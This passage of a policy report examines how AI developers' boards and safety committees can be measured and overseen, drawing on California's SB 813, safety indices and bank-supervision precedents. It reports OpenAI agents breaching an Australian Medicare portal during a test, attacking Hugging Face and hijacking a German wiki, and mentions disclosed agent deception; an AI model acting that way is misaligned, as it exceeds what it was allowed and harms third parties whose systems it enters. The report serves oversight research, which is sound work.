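1. At first, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify models, and a certificate would have been a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.
2. An amendment weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut.
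3. Legislators then dropped the protection and replaced the attorney general with a new state commission on AI safety.
4. The final law dropped the commission as well and gave the work to an existing agency.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of the bill in which the commission would have published two standards, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for safety. The final law requires the agency to set criteria for verifiers but not a safety standard that models must meet.

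Verifiers must be free of the assessed company's control and must not depend on it operationally. The company may pay them at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. This rule doesn't remove the verifier's larger incentive, which is to be hired again. If a verifier that charges $5 million a year advises a three-month delay that costs the developer $3 billion, the developer must still pay the full fee but can hire another verifier the next year. The state could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers, as the researchers in Gujarat did, or by requiring multi-year contracts.

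SB 813 states that no developer has to hire a verifier. It gives verifiers no right to enter a company and no power to stop a release. They must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, governance and funding, rather than on what they found at each developer. An audit may count as evidence in a lawsuit without settling it, which gives a careful developer some reason to pay for one, but a developer that expects to do badly can decline to hire a verifier.

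### Companies can shape external oversight too

Companies may help write the law a regulator operates under, even if they cannot dismiss the regulator. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. By his account, the bill would let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to one federal court in Washington, showed an imminent risk, and proved that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

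Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticizes the draft. A high bar has some merit, because a president who could easily stop training could use that power against a company he disliked. But a danger that is likely but not yet imminent might not meet the test, and by the time it did, 45 days might not be enough.

The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported a wider suspicion among experts and former government evaluators that the companies were calling for regulation partly to set its terms. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, which could be true even if the suspicion is correct. Toner and McCauley's warning about profit incentives applies to lobbying as much as to company boards, so moving oversight into government doesn't fully solve the problem.

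Wiblin reports that the draft would also stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation. If Congress passed it in that form, California could probably keep its list of approved verifiers, but it could not make developers use them.

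## How can anyone measure whether a board works?

Outsiders can measure fairly well how a developer's board is set up, but they know little about what it does and even less about whether it prevents harm. The published ratings of AI developers are mostly based on legal structure and written policies. Serious accidents are rare, so even dozens of trouble-free releases are weak evidence that a board prevents them. It is more useful to know when something went wrong, when the company noticed, and when it told its directors and the people affected. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health portal in June 2026, most of these dates became public, but apparently not the date OpenAI's directors heard about it.

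### Four kinds of measure

Measures of structure cover who sits on a board and who can remove them. Measures of process cover what the directors did, such as reading test results before a vote. Measures of decisions cover what the company did differently because of its board, and measures of outcomes cover harm or how quickly the company dealt with it.

A board is supposed to prevent harm by having the right people do the right work and make better decisions. This can fail at any step, as it did at India's National Stock Exchange. Outcomes matter most, but they depend most on luck, and data on them is the hardest to collect.

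| Kind | Indicator | Who could collect it | How a company could satisfy it without improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Share of directors whom a mission body can appoint and remove without anyone's consent | Anyone who can read the charter | Fill the mission body with allies |
| Structure | Safety committee members with technical knowledge and no business ties to the company | Researchers, from filings and biographies | Appoint experts too busy to do the job |
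| Process | Days the committee has a model's test results before it decides | An auditor, from dated records | Send the results early but bury the bad ones |
| Process | Share of serious staff warnings that reach the committee | An auditor, who could also survey staff anonymously | Class warnings as minor, or discourage staff from writing them down |
| Decisions | Releases that the committee delayed, changed or refused, with reasons | The committee | Propose an early date, then accept a "delay" to the date managers wanted |
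| Decisions | Share of the committee's conditions that managers met on time | An auditor | Agree only to easy conditions |
| Outcomes | Incidents found per million agent runs searched | The company, with regulators checking | Define incidents narrowly, or search where few are likely |
| Outcomes | Days from an incident to its discovery, and then to notice | The company and the affected organisation, from their logs | Start the clock late |

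Even a count of board seats can mislead if it leaves out conditions on how they are filled. Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust can appoint or remove one of the four only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If so, the trust can freely choose only three directors, and it may not be able to dismiss the chief executive without the help of someone the founders accepted. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so its account needs checking against the charter.

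The indicator on staff warnings covers a failure that employees say happened at OpenAI. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep the releases on schedule, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of New York Times reporting. OpenAI said that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. A safety committee would have had no reason to ask for better monitoring unless it had seen those emails.

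### Why zero vetoes can mean two things

Suppose managers finish ten models, and a strict safety committee would accept seven of them. If the managers know its standards, they submit those seven and hold back the other three for more work, so the committee approves everything it sees. A passive committee would receive all ten and approve them. Both committees have zero vetoes, although the strict one kept three dangerous models off the market.

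A veto happens only when managers misjudge the committee or decide to test it. The number of vetoes therefore measures how often the two sides surprise each other rather than how strict the committee is. An erratic committee could issue more vetoes than a strict one whose standards everyone understands.

To tell the two committees apart, an auditor would need a record of what managers changed before they asked for approval. Dated launch plans, the internal safety group's recommendations, and any questions committee members asked in advance would help. The auditor could compare the first plan for each model with what the company released. Some doubt about the cause would remain, because managers might have made the same changes for commercial reasons.

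Outsiders can also test a board when its membership changes. If a stricter director joins a committee, managers need time to learn the new standard, so delays and refusals should rise for a while and then fall. OpenAI's committee may have gained a stricter member when Paul Christiano joined. If the committee published the dates of its interventions, outsiders could look for this pattern, though a few models would not be enough to establish it.

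### What the existing ratings measure

The best-known rating comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas. One area, "Governance & Accountability", has four indicators. The first is whether a company's legal structure contains enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. The other three are whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and whether employees can safely use it.

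None of the four covers what a board knew before a release or whether the board changed that release. Another area, "Current Harms", comes closer to measuring outcomes. It includes models' results on safety tests, their safeguards, and how companies responded to publicly reported incidents.

| Developer | Governance and accountability | Current harms | Overall score, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
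| Anthropic | B | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | 1.32 |
| xAI | F | F | 0.65 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

(The other three developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, all scored below 0.9.)

Governance and harm grades rise and fall together in this table, but that is weak evidence that good governance prevents harm. The experts knew which company they were grading, so a good or bad impression in one area could have affected their grades in another. They also used discretion in weighing the indicators and relied mostly on company disclosures. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify individual companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were true.

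A company could improve its governance grade by publishing a good whistleblowing policy, even if it didn't follow the policy. The indicator on track records makes this harder. For instance, reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, fifteen days before OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal and less than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI led the index in risk assessment at the time, so its grade gave readers no warning of either incident. The institute's written comments were more useful. Both incidents happened during internal tests, and the institute had noted that outside testing of OpenAI's model finished only after a period of broad internal use. It had recommended that the company assess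 the risks of internal use beforehand.

SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks that developers publish. It looks at how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for them. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". It has since updated the ratings, most recently in July 2026.

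*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies this kind of scoring to twelve developers. A company that copied every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Developers could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by using existing practices.

But these scores rate written commitments. SaferAI gave Google a low mark despite its good safety research because Google's policies contained few firm promises. A company could quickly raise its score by publishing a stricter framework, even if its managers didn't follow it. A framework still gives a board definite rules to enforce, so a low score is a stronger reason for concern than a high score is for confidence.

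### The report that a public benefit corporation owes

The statement that Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to send its stockholders at least every two years has four parts:

1. the objectives that the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects;
2. the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress;
3. objective factual information, based on those standards, about how far the company has met the objectives;
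4. an assessment of its success.

The third part could include outcomes, but the board decides what to count. An AI developer could make advancing safety research its objective, adopt the number of published papers as its standard, and report that it had published forty. That report might well satisfy the statute, but it would not show whether the directors had looked closely at a single release.

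The stated purpose can also change. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic promised in its 2021 certificate of incorporation to develop AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording suits a company worried about catastrophe, but progress toward either goal can't be measured without further definition. Willison also points out that a PBC does not have to make the annual public tax filing required of American nonprofits.

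Anthropic has published a Public Benefit Report for 2026. OpenAI Group became a PBC in October 2025, so Delaware law does not require its first statement until October 2027. OpenAI has separately promised annual reports on its mission, but the first had not appeared by September 2026.

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told reporters that the real test will come when public benefit is costly. Her comment suggests a better measure than counting papers. A board could list each decision in which it put the public benefit ahead of stockholders' money, with an estimate of the cost. If the list stayed empty for years, readers could ask whether the two interests had really never conflicted. A company might pad the list with delays it would have accepted anyway, so the board should also record what managers originally proposed.

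HeadTopics reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The pledge is easy to verify and may do a great deal of good. Keeping it would show generosity, but a board could do that and still approve a dangerous model.

### Do governance scores predict anything in other fields?

Ordinary companies have had governance ratings for decades, and researchers have tested whether the ratings predict anything. In *Rating the Ratings* (2010), Robert Daines, Ian Gow and David Larcker examined scores that four commercial firms sold to investors. They checked whether companies with good scores later had fewer corrections to their accounts, fewer shareholder lawsuits, better profits or better stock returns than those with bad scores.

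The scores mostly predicted little or nothing. One that drew heavily on accounting data did somewhat better, but its predictive power was still limited. The four firms also barely agreed about which companies had good governance. RiskMetrics, one of the four, gave companies ratings that had little connection with its own advice on how to vote at their meetings.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli got a more encouraging result by measuring something narrower. For *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), they built an index of how much power risk managers had at more than seventy large US bank holding companies. The index recorded whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also recorded whether the board's risk committee met often and had an independent member with banking experience.

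Banks that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their stocks fell less on the worst trading days. The economists also followed banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that a higher score in one year went with lower risk in the next. This timing supports the idea that powerful risk officers made banks safer, but it doesn't prove it, because a bank with a cautious culture might both pay its risk officer well and avoid risky loans. The economists tried several statistical methods to address this, but they could not assign risk officers to banks at random.

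The bank index may have worked better because it measured the power of people whose job was to prevent the harm in question. An equivalent for AI developers would compare the head of safety's pay and rank with those of the head of research, and record whether the head of safety can go straight to the board. The Future of Life Institute similarly recommends an executive risk officer and clear decision-making authority for Google DeepMind.

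However, the banks could not have been trying to score well on the index, because it did not yet exist. If investors or regulators began to score the pay of safety chiefs, companies could raise that pay without giving the chiefs more influence, which would make the measure less informative.

AI researchers also have far fewer companies to study. Across nine developers, a correlation between governance grades and later incidents would have to be at least about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A weaker correlation could easily be due to chance. Ellul and Yerramilli also had daily stock prices, which show how much risk investors see in a bank long before it fails, while AI safety has no comparable daily measure.

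### What does a clean record prove?

Counting the disasters under each board would be simpler, but a clean record over a small number of releases can't rule out a substantial risk. Suppose a developer has released 20 models without a serious incident, and each release carries the same unknown risk, p. The chance of 20 clean releases in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which is just under 5% if p is 14%. So we can say with 95% confidence only that the risk per release is below about 14%, or one in seven.

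The developer would need about 299 clean releases to show with the same confidence that the risk is below 1%. That would take 15 years at 20 releases a year.

A clean record is some evidence that a board works. Suppose each release has a 1% risk of an incident under a good board and a 5% risk under a bad one. The chance of getting through 20 releases without an incident is then 82% with the good board and 36% with the bad one. Someone who initially thought the two boards equally likely should, after 20 clean releases, be about 70% confident that the developer has the good one.

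Detecting a smaller difference takes much more evidence. If releases carry a 2% risk under one board and a 1% risk under another, researchers would need about 2,300 releases under each board to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. No frontier developer has released close to that many models.

These calculations assume, unrealistically, that releases are independent. Successive models share training methods, safeguards and staff, so a single hidden flaw could affect all of them. If the 20 releases came from five families whose members succeed or fail together, they would count as only five observations, and the upper bound would rise from 14% to 45%.

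They also assume that the risk stays the same. A developer's models become more capable each year, so 20 safe releases of models that could not attack a computer network are weak evidence about the safety of one that can. The count also includes only the incidents that somebody noticed. If only half of serious incidents were noticed, the 14% bound would roughly double.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can provide more data. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents.

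A company that searches this hard will find more incidents than one that doesn't. OpenAI has the largest known number, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs a research nonprofit, blames the company's poor security and careless training. He may be right, but thorough searching could also explain the high count. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it looked.

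Incident counts also depend on whether companies are willing to disclose incidents. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

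Outsiders keep their own lists of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, for example, has logged the breach of the Australian portal as incident 1707. Researchers can use it as a record that no developer can edit, but it relies on published reports, so it cannot include undisclosed incidents.

### Timing the Medicare breach

The breach of the Australian portal has an unusually complete set of dates. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal, which publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an unreleased agent to research medical spending. The agent hacked into the portal and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

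In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time and come from a timeline based on those messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Event | Date | Days after access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, about 4–5am | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
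| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42am | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September, 2.12pm | 84 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September, 6pm | 88 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 92 |
| OpenAI's directors hear of it | Apparently not public | Unknown |

The agent got in when it was still 18 June in the United States, which is the date The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives. Counting from that date to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days, but the true interval was about 83.

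The 83 days are more informative as two separate delays than as a total. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and then at least 29 more to tell the agency. The first delay was a failure of monitoring. During the second, OpenAI knew about a security hole in another country's health portal, but the portal's operators did not.

OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes people's time, but the agency could have helped. It confirmed the vulnerability within five days of receiving the email, including the day and a half the message sat unread in a public mailbox. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

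The most useful date for judging the board is when the Safety and Security Committee learned of the breach, which does not appear to be public. If the committee heard in mid-August, its members share responsibility for four weeks of silence. If they first heard in September, the fault lay in how managers report to the committee, and the remedy would be a reporting deadline. If nobody told them until the news broke, the committee was hardly overseeing this part of the company.

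Time to discovery is a flawed measure because it covers only incidents that somebody discovers. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past tests after the Hugging Face attack, and Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have found it without the company's email. A developer that never reviewed its old records could report an excellent average because its worst cases would have no discovery date. The measure therefore needs to be read alongside how much past activity the company has searched. OpenAI says it is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

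Companies can also choose when a disclosure deadline starts. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by its models that nobody intended. According to an Australian official's summary of press reports, the deadlines are six business days for incidents "ready for disclosure" and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so it could meet the first deadline every time and still take a long time to disclose incidents. Counting from when an incident first appears in the company's own logs would prevent this.

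*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the framework's first disclosures on 17 September. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so the public learned of the incidents about 39 to 115 days after they were discovered. These cases came before the new deadlines and provide a baseline for judging later cases.

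The date a company tells the victim is a better guide to its honesty than the date it tells the public. In the Medicare case, the agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Severity labels are also unreliable. Services Australia first classed the breach as "low" impact, but the deputy prime minister later called it "utterly unacceptable". A board that asked to hear only about "serious" incidents might never have heard about this one.

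### What could a board publish?

A safety committee could start with five things, none of which requires a new law or reveals how to build a dangerous model:

1. For each significant incident, the dates on which it happened, the company first recorded it, the committee learned of it and the affected party received notice.
2. For each major release, the date on which the committee received the test results, what it asked for, and how the final release differed from the managers' first plan.
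3. The number of staff warnings about safety, how many reached the committee, and how long staff waited for an answer.
4. The amount of agent activity that the company searched for incidents, alongside the number it found.
5. The results of drills in which an outside evaluator plants a realistic warning and sees whether it reaches the committee.

The drills would be new, and they deal with the shortage of real accidents. An evaluator could run ten a year and tell only the committee's chair. If four of the ten test warnings never reached the committee, it would know it had a serious problem without waiting for a disaster. Managers might respond by forwarding everything, so the evaluator should also check whether the committee can pick out the important warnings.

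The committee would have to delay publishing some details. Disclosing a vulnerability before its owner has fixed it would help attackers, and the committee might speak less freely if its discussions appeared within days. The committee could publish the dates promptly and the reasons six months later. Employees who raised concerns would need anonymity, which is hard to protect when a company receives only a few warnings.

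Someone outside the company would also need to check the figures, because otherwise the company would be assessing itself. An auditor could compare the committee's dates with server logs and the records of affected organisations. The Australian documents made this kind of comparison possible for Medicare. Bank supervisors already rate boards using confidential records, which are much better evidence than anything a developer is likely to publish voluntarily.

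Even accurate figures would not show whether good results came from the board or from the managers. A company with cautious executives could have quick notices and few incidents even if its committee did nothing. The second measure comes closest to isolating the board's contribution, because it compares what managers wanted with what happened after the directors got involved. But managers who expected the comparison could first propose a plan they never meant to carry out, and only internal messages would reveal this.

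## How can a regulator judge a board without choosing its members?

A regulator can influence a board a great deal without choosing its members. It can set rules for who may serve and what directors must do, reject unsuitable candidates, and rate the board's work. It can also attach conditions to a deal the company wants, order a new committee as part of a settlement, or make executives certify the company's disclosures. AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly require developers to assign responsibilities and publish their plans, and none includes a test of how well directors oversee safety.

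### Giving each duty to a named person

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible because so many decisions had passed through committees. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, a bank must assign each of its most important responsibilities to a named person. The chief executive, the board's chair and the chairs of its risk, audit and pay committees all need a regulator's approval before they start, though ordinary non-executive directors do not.

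Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager in charge of that area, but must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time of the move, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the main contractor was ready. A review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May also criticised the board for not questioning the timetable closely enough, but the regulators did not fine any non-executive directors. In practice, personal duties of this kind fall most heavily on executives.

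In a 2020 Prudential Regulation Authority survey, about 95% of senior managers said the regime had improved behaviour. They were answering their own supervisor, so this is weak evidence. Fines under the regime have been rare. In July 2025, the government and the regulators proposed simplifying it to halve the burden on firms.

A similar rule for AI would require each developer to name the director and the executive responsible for catastrophic risk. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, a regulator would know whose decisions to examine. The company could still choose people who never disagree with the chief executive.

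### Rejecting a candidate

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and checks whether their directors are "fit and proper". The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) sets out five criteria:

- **Experience**: whether the candidate has enough practical experience and theoretical knowledge for the post.
- **Reputation**: whether anything in the candidate's past, such as a criminal case, casts doubt on his or her integrity.
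- **Conflicts of interest and independence of mind**: whether the candidate has ties that could affect decisions, and can resist pressure from colleagues.
- **Time commitment**: whether other jobs leave enough time for this one.
- **Collective suitability**: whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs.

A new appointment, a change of role or new facts about a sitting director can trigger an assessment, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates guide to management*. A bank is mainly responsible for finding suitable people, and the ECB acts as a "gatekeeper". The ECB can interview candidates and approve them, with or without conditions, or refuse them, but it cannot propose its own.

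Denmark is outside the ECB's supervision but applies the same European banking law. In 2018, during a money-laundering scandal at Danske Bank, the bank's board chose Jacob Aarup-Andersen, one of its executives, as the next chief executive. The Danish regulator refused to approve him because he lacked experience in some parts of the business, but it left the board to choose someone else.

Regulators rarely issue formal refusals, partly because banks withdraw candidates who seem likely to fail. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how strict the check is, as is the number of vetoes for a safety committee, for the same reason.

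The cooperative banks' association EACB called a draft of the ECB's guide "very prescriptive" and worried about candidates' fundamental rights. It also argued that too much detail could make the assessments less predictable. The guide is not legally binding, as Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers* notes, so national law still determines some of what the ECB can require.

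Collective suitability would be the most useful criterion for AI developers. It requires enough directors, but not necessarily all, to understand how models work. In October 2026, a regulator applying this test would probably have asked Anthropic to add an AI specialist to its safety and risk committee, which had none.

Independence of mind is much harder to check. A regulator can find out whether a candidate owns shares or has worked with the chief executive, but it can only guess from an interview whether she would vote against him with billions of dollars at stake.

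### Rating the board's work

A rating judges directors on what they do after they have taken their seats. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness*, which the US central bank issued in February 2021, applies mainly to American bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. An effective board, in this guidance, does five things:

1. It sets a clear strategy and decides how much risk the firm may take.
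2. It tells managers what information it needs, and asks for more when their reports are incomplete or unclear.
3. It holds senior managers to account, including through their pay, and reviews whistleblowers' reports.
4. It protects the independence of the risk managers and internal auditors, who can go to its committees directly.
5. It chooses members with the right mix of skills, and regularly examines its own weaknesses.

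The guidance gives examples instead of fixed rules. Directors might talk to staff below the chief executive's immediate team, meet the Federal Reserve's supervisors, or hire outside advisers. Debevoise's *Federal Reserve Board Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021) explains that examiners use the five attributes when they rate a firm's governance and controls. It adds that the guidance is meant to separate the board's job from management's more clearly than before.

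This approach would suit AI because the examiner does not have to know how dangerous a model is. In the earlier example, an early release carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, but managers might tell the board it was 0.1%. An examiner could ask whether the directors had decided beforehand how much risk they would accept, whether they had spoken to the safety team without managers present, and what they did to check an estimate that favoured the release.

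The Federal Reserve gives each large firm three ratings, for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A firm that is not "well managed" faces limits on acquisitions and new activities. Until 2026, one "Deficient-1" rating was enough to lose that status. The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one in November 2025 to end this rule (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). A firm can now have one Deficient-1 rating and still count as well managed if its other two ratings are high enough. Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, said the change "effectively redefines the term 'well managed'" and would weaken oversight of large banks (FindKnowDo's *Fed Finalizes Revisions to Rating System for Large Financial Institutions*).

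American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that roughly 80% of large institutions now count as well managed, compared with about 60% in 2025 and less than 40% in 2024. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) compares the end of December 2025 with the end of January 2026. The new definition of "well managed" took effect between those dates, and banks cannot have improved that much in a month. The earlier rise, from under 40% to about 60%, happened under the old definition, so it may reflect better management, more lenient examiners or both.

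Silicon Valley Bank is a good test of whether such ratings work. Supervisors rated its governance and controls Deficient-1 in August 2022, and the bank collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank's directors had not received adequate information about its risks and had not held managers to account. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. Examiners had identified the right problem but did not make the bank fix it in time. Under the 2026 definition, the bank might well have counted as well managed in August 2022, because supervisors considered its capital and liquidity satisfactory.

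The regulator also had governance problems. A later independent review of the failure found that having too many committees had delayed supervisors' decisions and made it unclear who was accountable for them. In October 2026 the Federal Reserve announced it would reorganise supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader (Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026)).

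A bad rating works better when it leads to a costly penalty. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until its governance improved. Wells Fargo agreed to replace four directors that year, and the Federal Reserve did not pick their successors. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025. An AI regulator could cap a developer's computing power until its board improved.

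Supervisors normally keep these ratings confidential. Silicon Valley Bank's rating became public only because the Federal Reserve released it in April 2023 with its review of the bank's failure. Secrecy encourages banks to be frank and avoids starting a run on a weak bank. AI developers have no depositors who might panic, so an AI regulator could publish at least a summary.

### Agreeing not to object, on conditions

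The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their powers over charities to influence OpenAI's boards in 2025, without a law about AI or boards. A charity has no shareholders, and the public it serves cannot normally sue, so states rely on their attorneys general to protect its assets and purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and operated in California, so both offices had a say when it proposed to restructure the business it controlled.

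They had leverage because they could ask a court to stop the deal. Each agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted conditions, including the ones on the Safety and Security Committee and the Foundation's power over the company's board. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the result is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

Both offices kept some ability to monitor OpenAI. California gets notice before a change of control or mission, and Delaware gets notice before significant changes in governance. Both can also investigate a charity and demand its records under their ordinary powers.

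If OpenAI broke the conditions, an attorney general could sue the Foundation and its directors and ask a judge to order them to comply. In serious cases the judge could remove directors. Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse, but a judge would be very reluctant to do that to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, worried that attorneys general would lose this power over OpenAI's business. While the nonprofit ran OpenAI directly, an attorney general could sue it over how it managed the company. After the restructuring, the officials might find themselves "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment". Both writers had signed an open letter, which Whitmer helped to organise, opposing the original plan. They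 wrote before the final terms, which partly address their concern because the company's own charter puts the mission first on safety matters. But an attorney general would still act mainly through the Foundation, most of whose directors also sit on the company's board.

Conditional non-objection works only when a company needs something from the regulator. Before October 2025, the attorneys general could hold up a deal that OpenAI badly wanted. Undoing the deal now would harm investors and employees who relied on it, so a court would probably prefer a smaller remedy. Both attorneys general are elected, so their successors will decide how closely to watch OpenAI. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the same chance to set terms for its trust.

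### Ordering a committee in a settlement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, changed the structure of Facebook's board in 2019. Facebook had promised in a 2012 settlement not to deceive users about their privacy. The FTC alleged that the company had broken that promise, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order.

The order required a privacy committee of independent directors. The FTC did not choose them. A separate, independent nominating committee had to recommend people who could understand privacy policies and compliance programmes, and the FTC said that only a supermajority of the board could dismiss them. The privacy committee approved the company's privacy compliance officers, and Mark Zuckerberg could not remove them by himself. An outside assessor examined the privacy programme and reported to both the committee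 and the FTC. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers had to certify every quarter that the programme met the order's requirements, and a false certification could lead to personal penalties.

This design is much more detailed than anything in AI law. It gives the committee its own source of information and protects both its members and the staff it relies on. But two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did not change the business incentives behind Facebook's conduct.

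In May 2023 the FTC claimed that Facebook's owner, Meta, had not fully complied. It alleged that the company had misled parents about who could contact their children in its Messenger Kids app, and cited gaps the assessor had found in the privacy programme. It proposed to stop Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme was working. Meta called the proposal a "political stunt" and fought it in court.

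If the FTC was right, Meta had created the required committee but its programme was still deficient. The assessor's findings show that the order gave the regulator better information, but not that the committee could make managers act on the findings.

A settlement order also comes only after a company has done something wrong. That is acceptable for many privacy violations, which a company can correct and pay for, but much less acceptable for an AI catastrophe. An order could still be useful after a smaller incident. For example, a regulator that settled a case over the Medicare breach could require the company to send every serious warning to a safety committee within a fixed number of days.

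### Making executives sign

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to certify its financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. The signature is meant to make executives check the report and to stop them from claiming later that they didn't know about problems in it.

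Prosecutors soon tested this at HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, had signed the reports, but he said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Even with a signature, prosecutors still have to prove what the signer knew.

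Evidence on whether certification gives investors useful information is mixed. In the summer of 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ordered executives at several hundred of the largest companies to certify their companies' accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found little reaction in share prices. Beverly Hirtle looked only at bank holding companies and found that their shares rose when executives certified. Outsiders find it hard to judge what a bank owns, so a sworn statement may have been more informative there. AI developers are at least as hard for outsiders to judge, which is a reason to expect that signed safety reports would be informative too.

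Safety reports, however, have no equivalent of the detailed accounting rules for financial statements. An executive who certifies that a model is "adequately safe" takes little legal risk, because the claim is hard to prove false. A certificate that the safety committee received all the test results 14 days before the vote would be much easier to check.

### What AI law requires of boards

The most specific provisions are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it gives developers a straightforward way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers "systemic risks", such as a model escaping human control or helping people make weapons.

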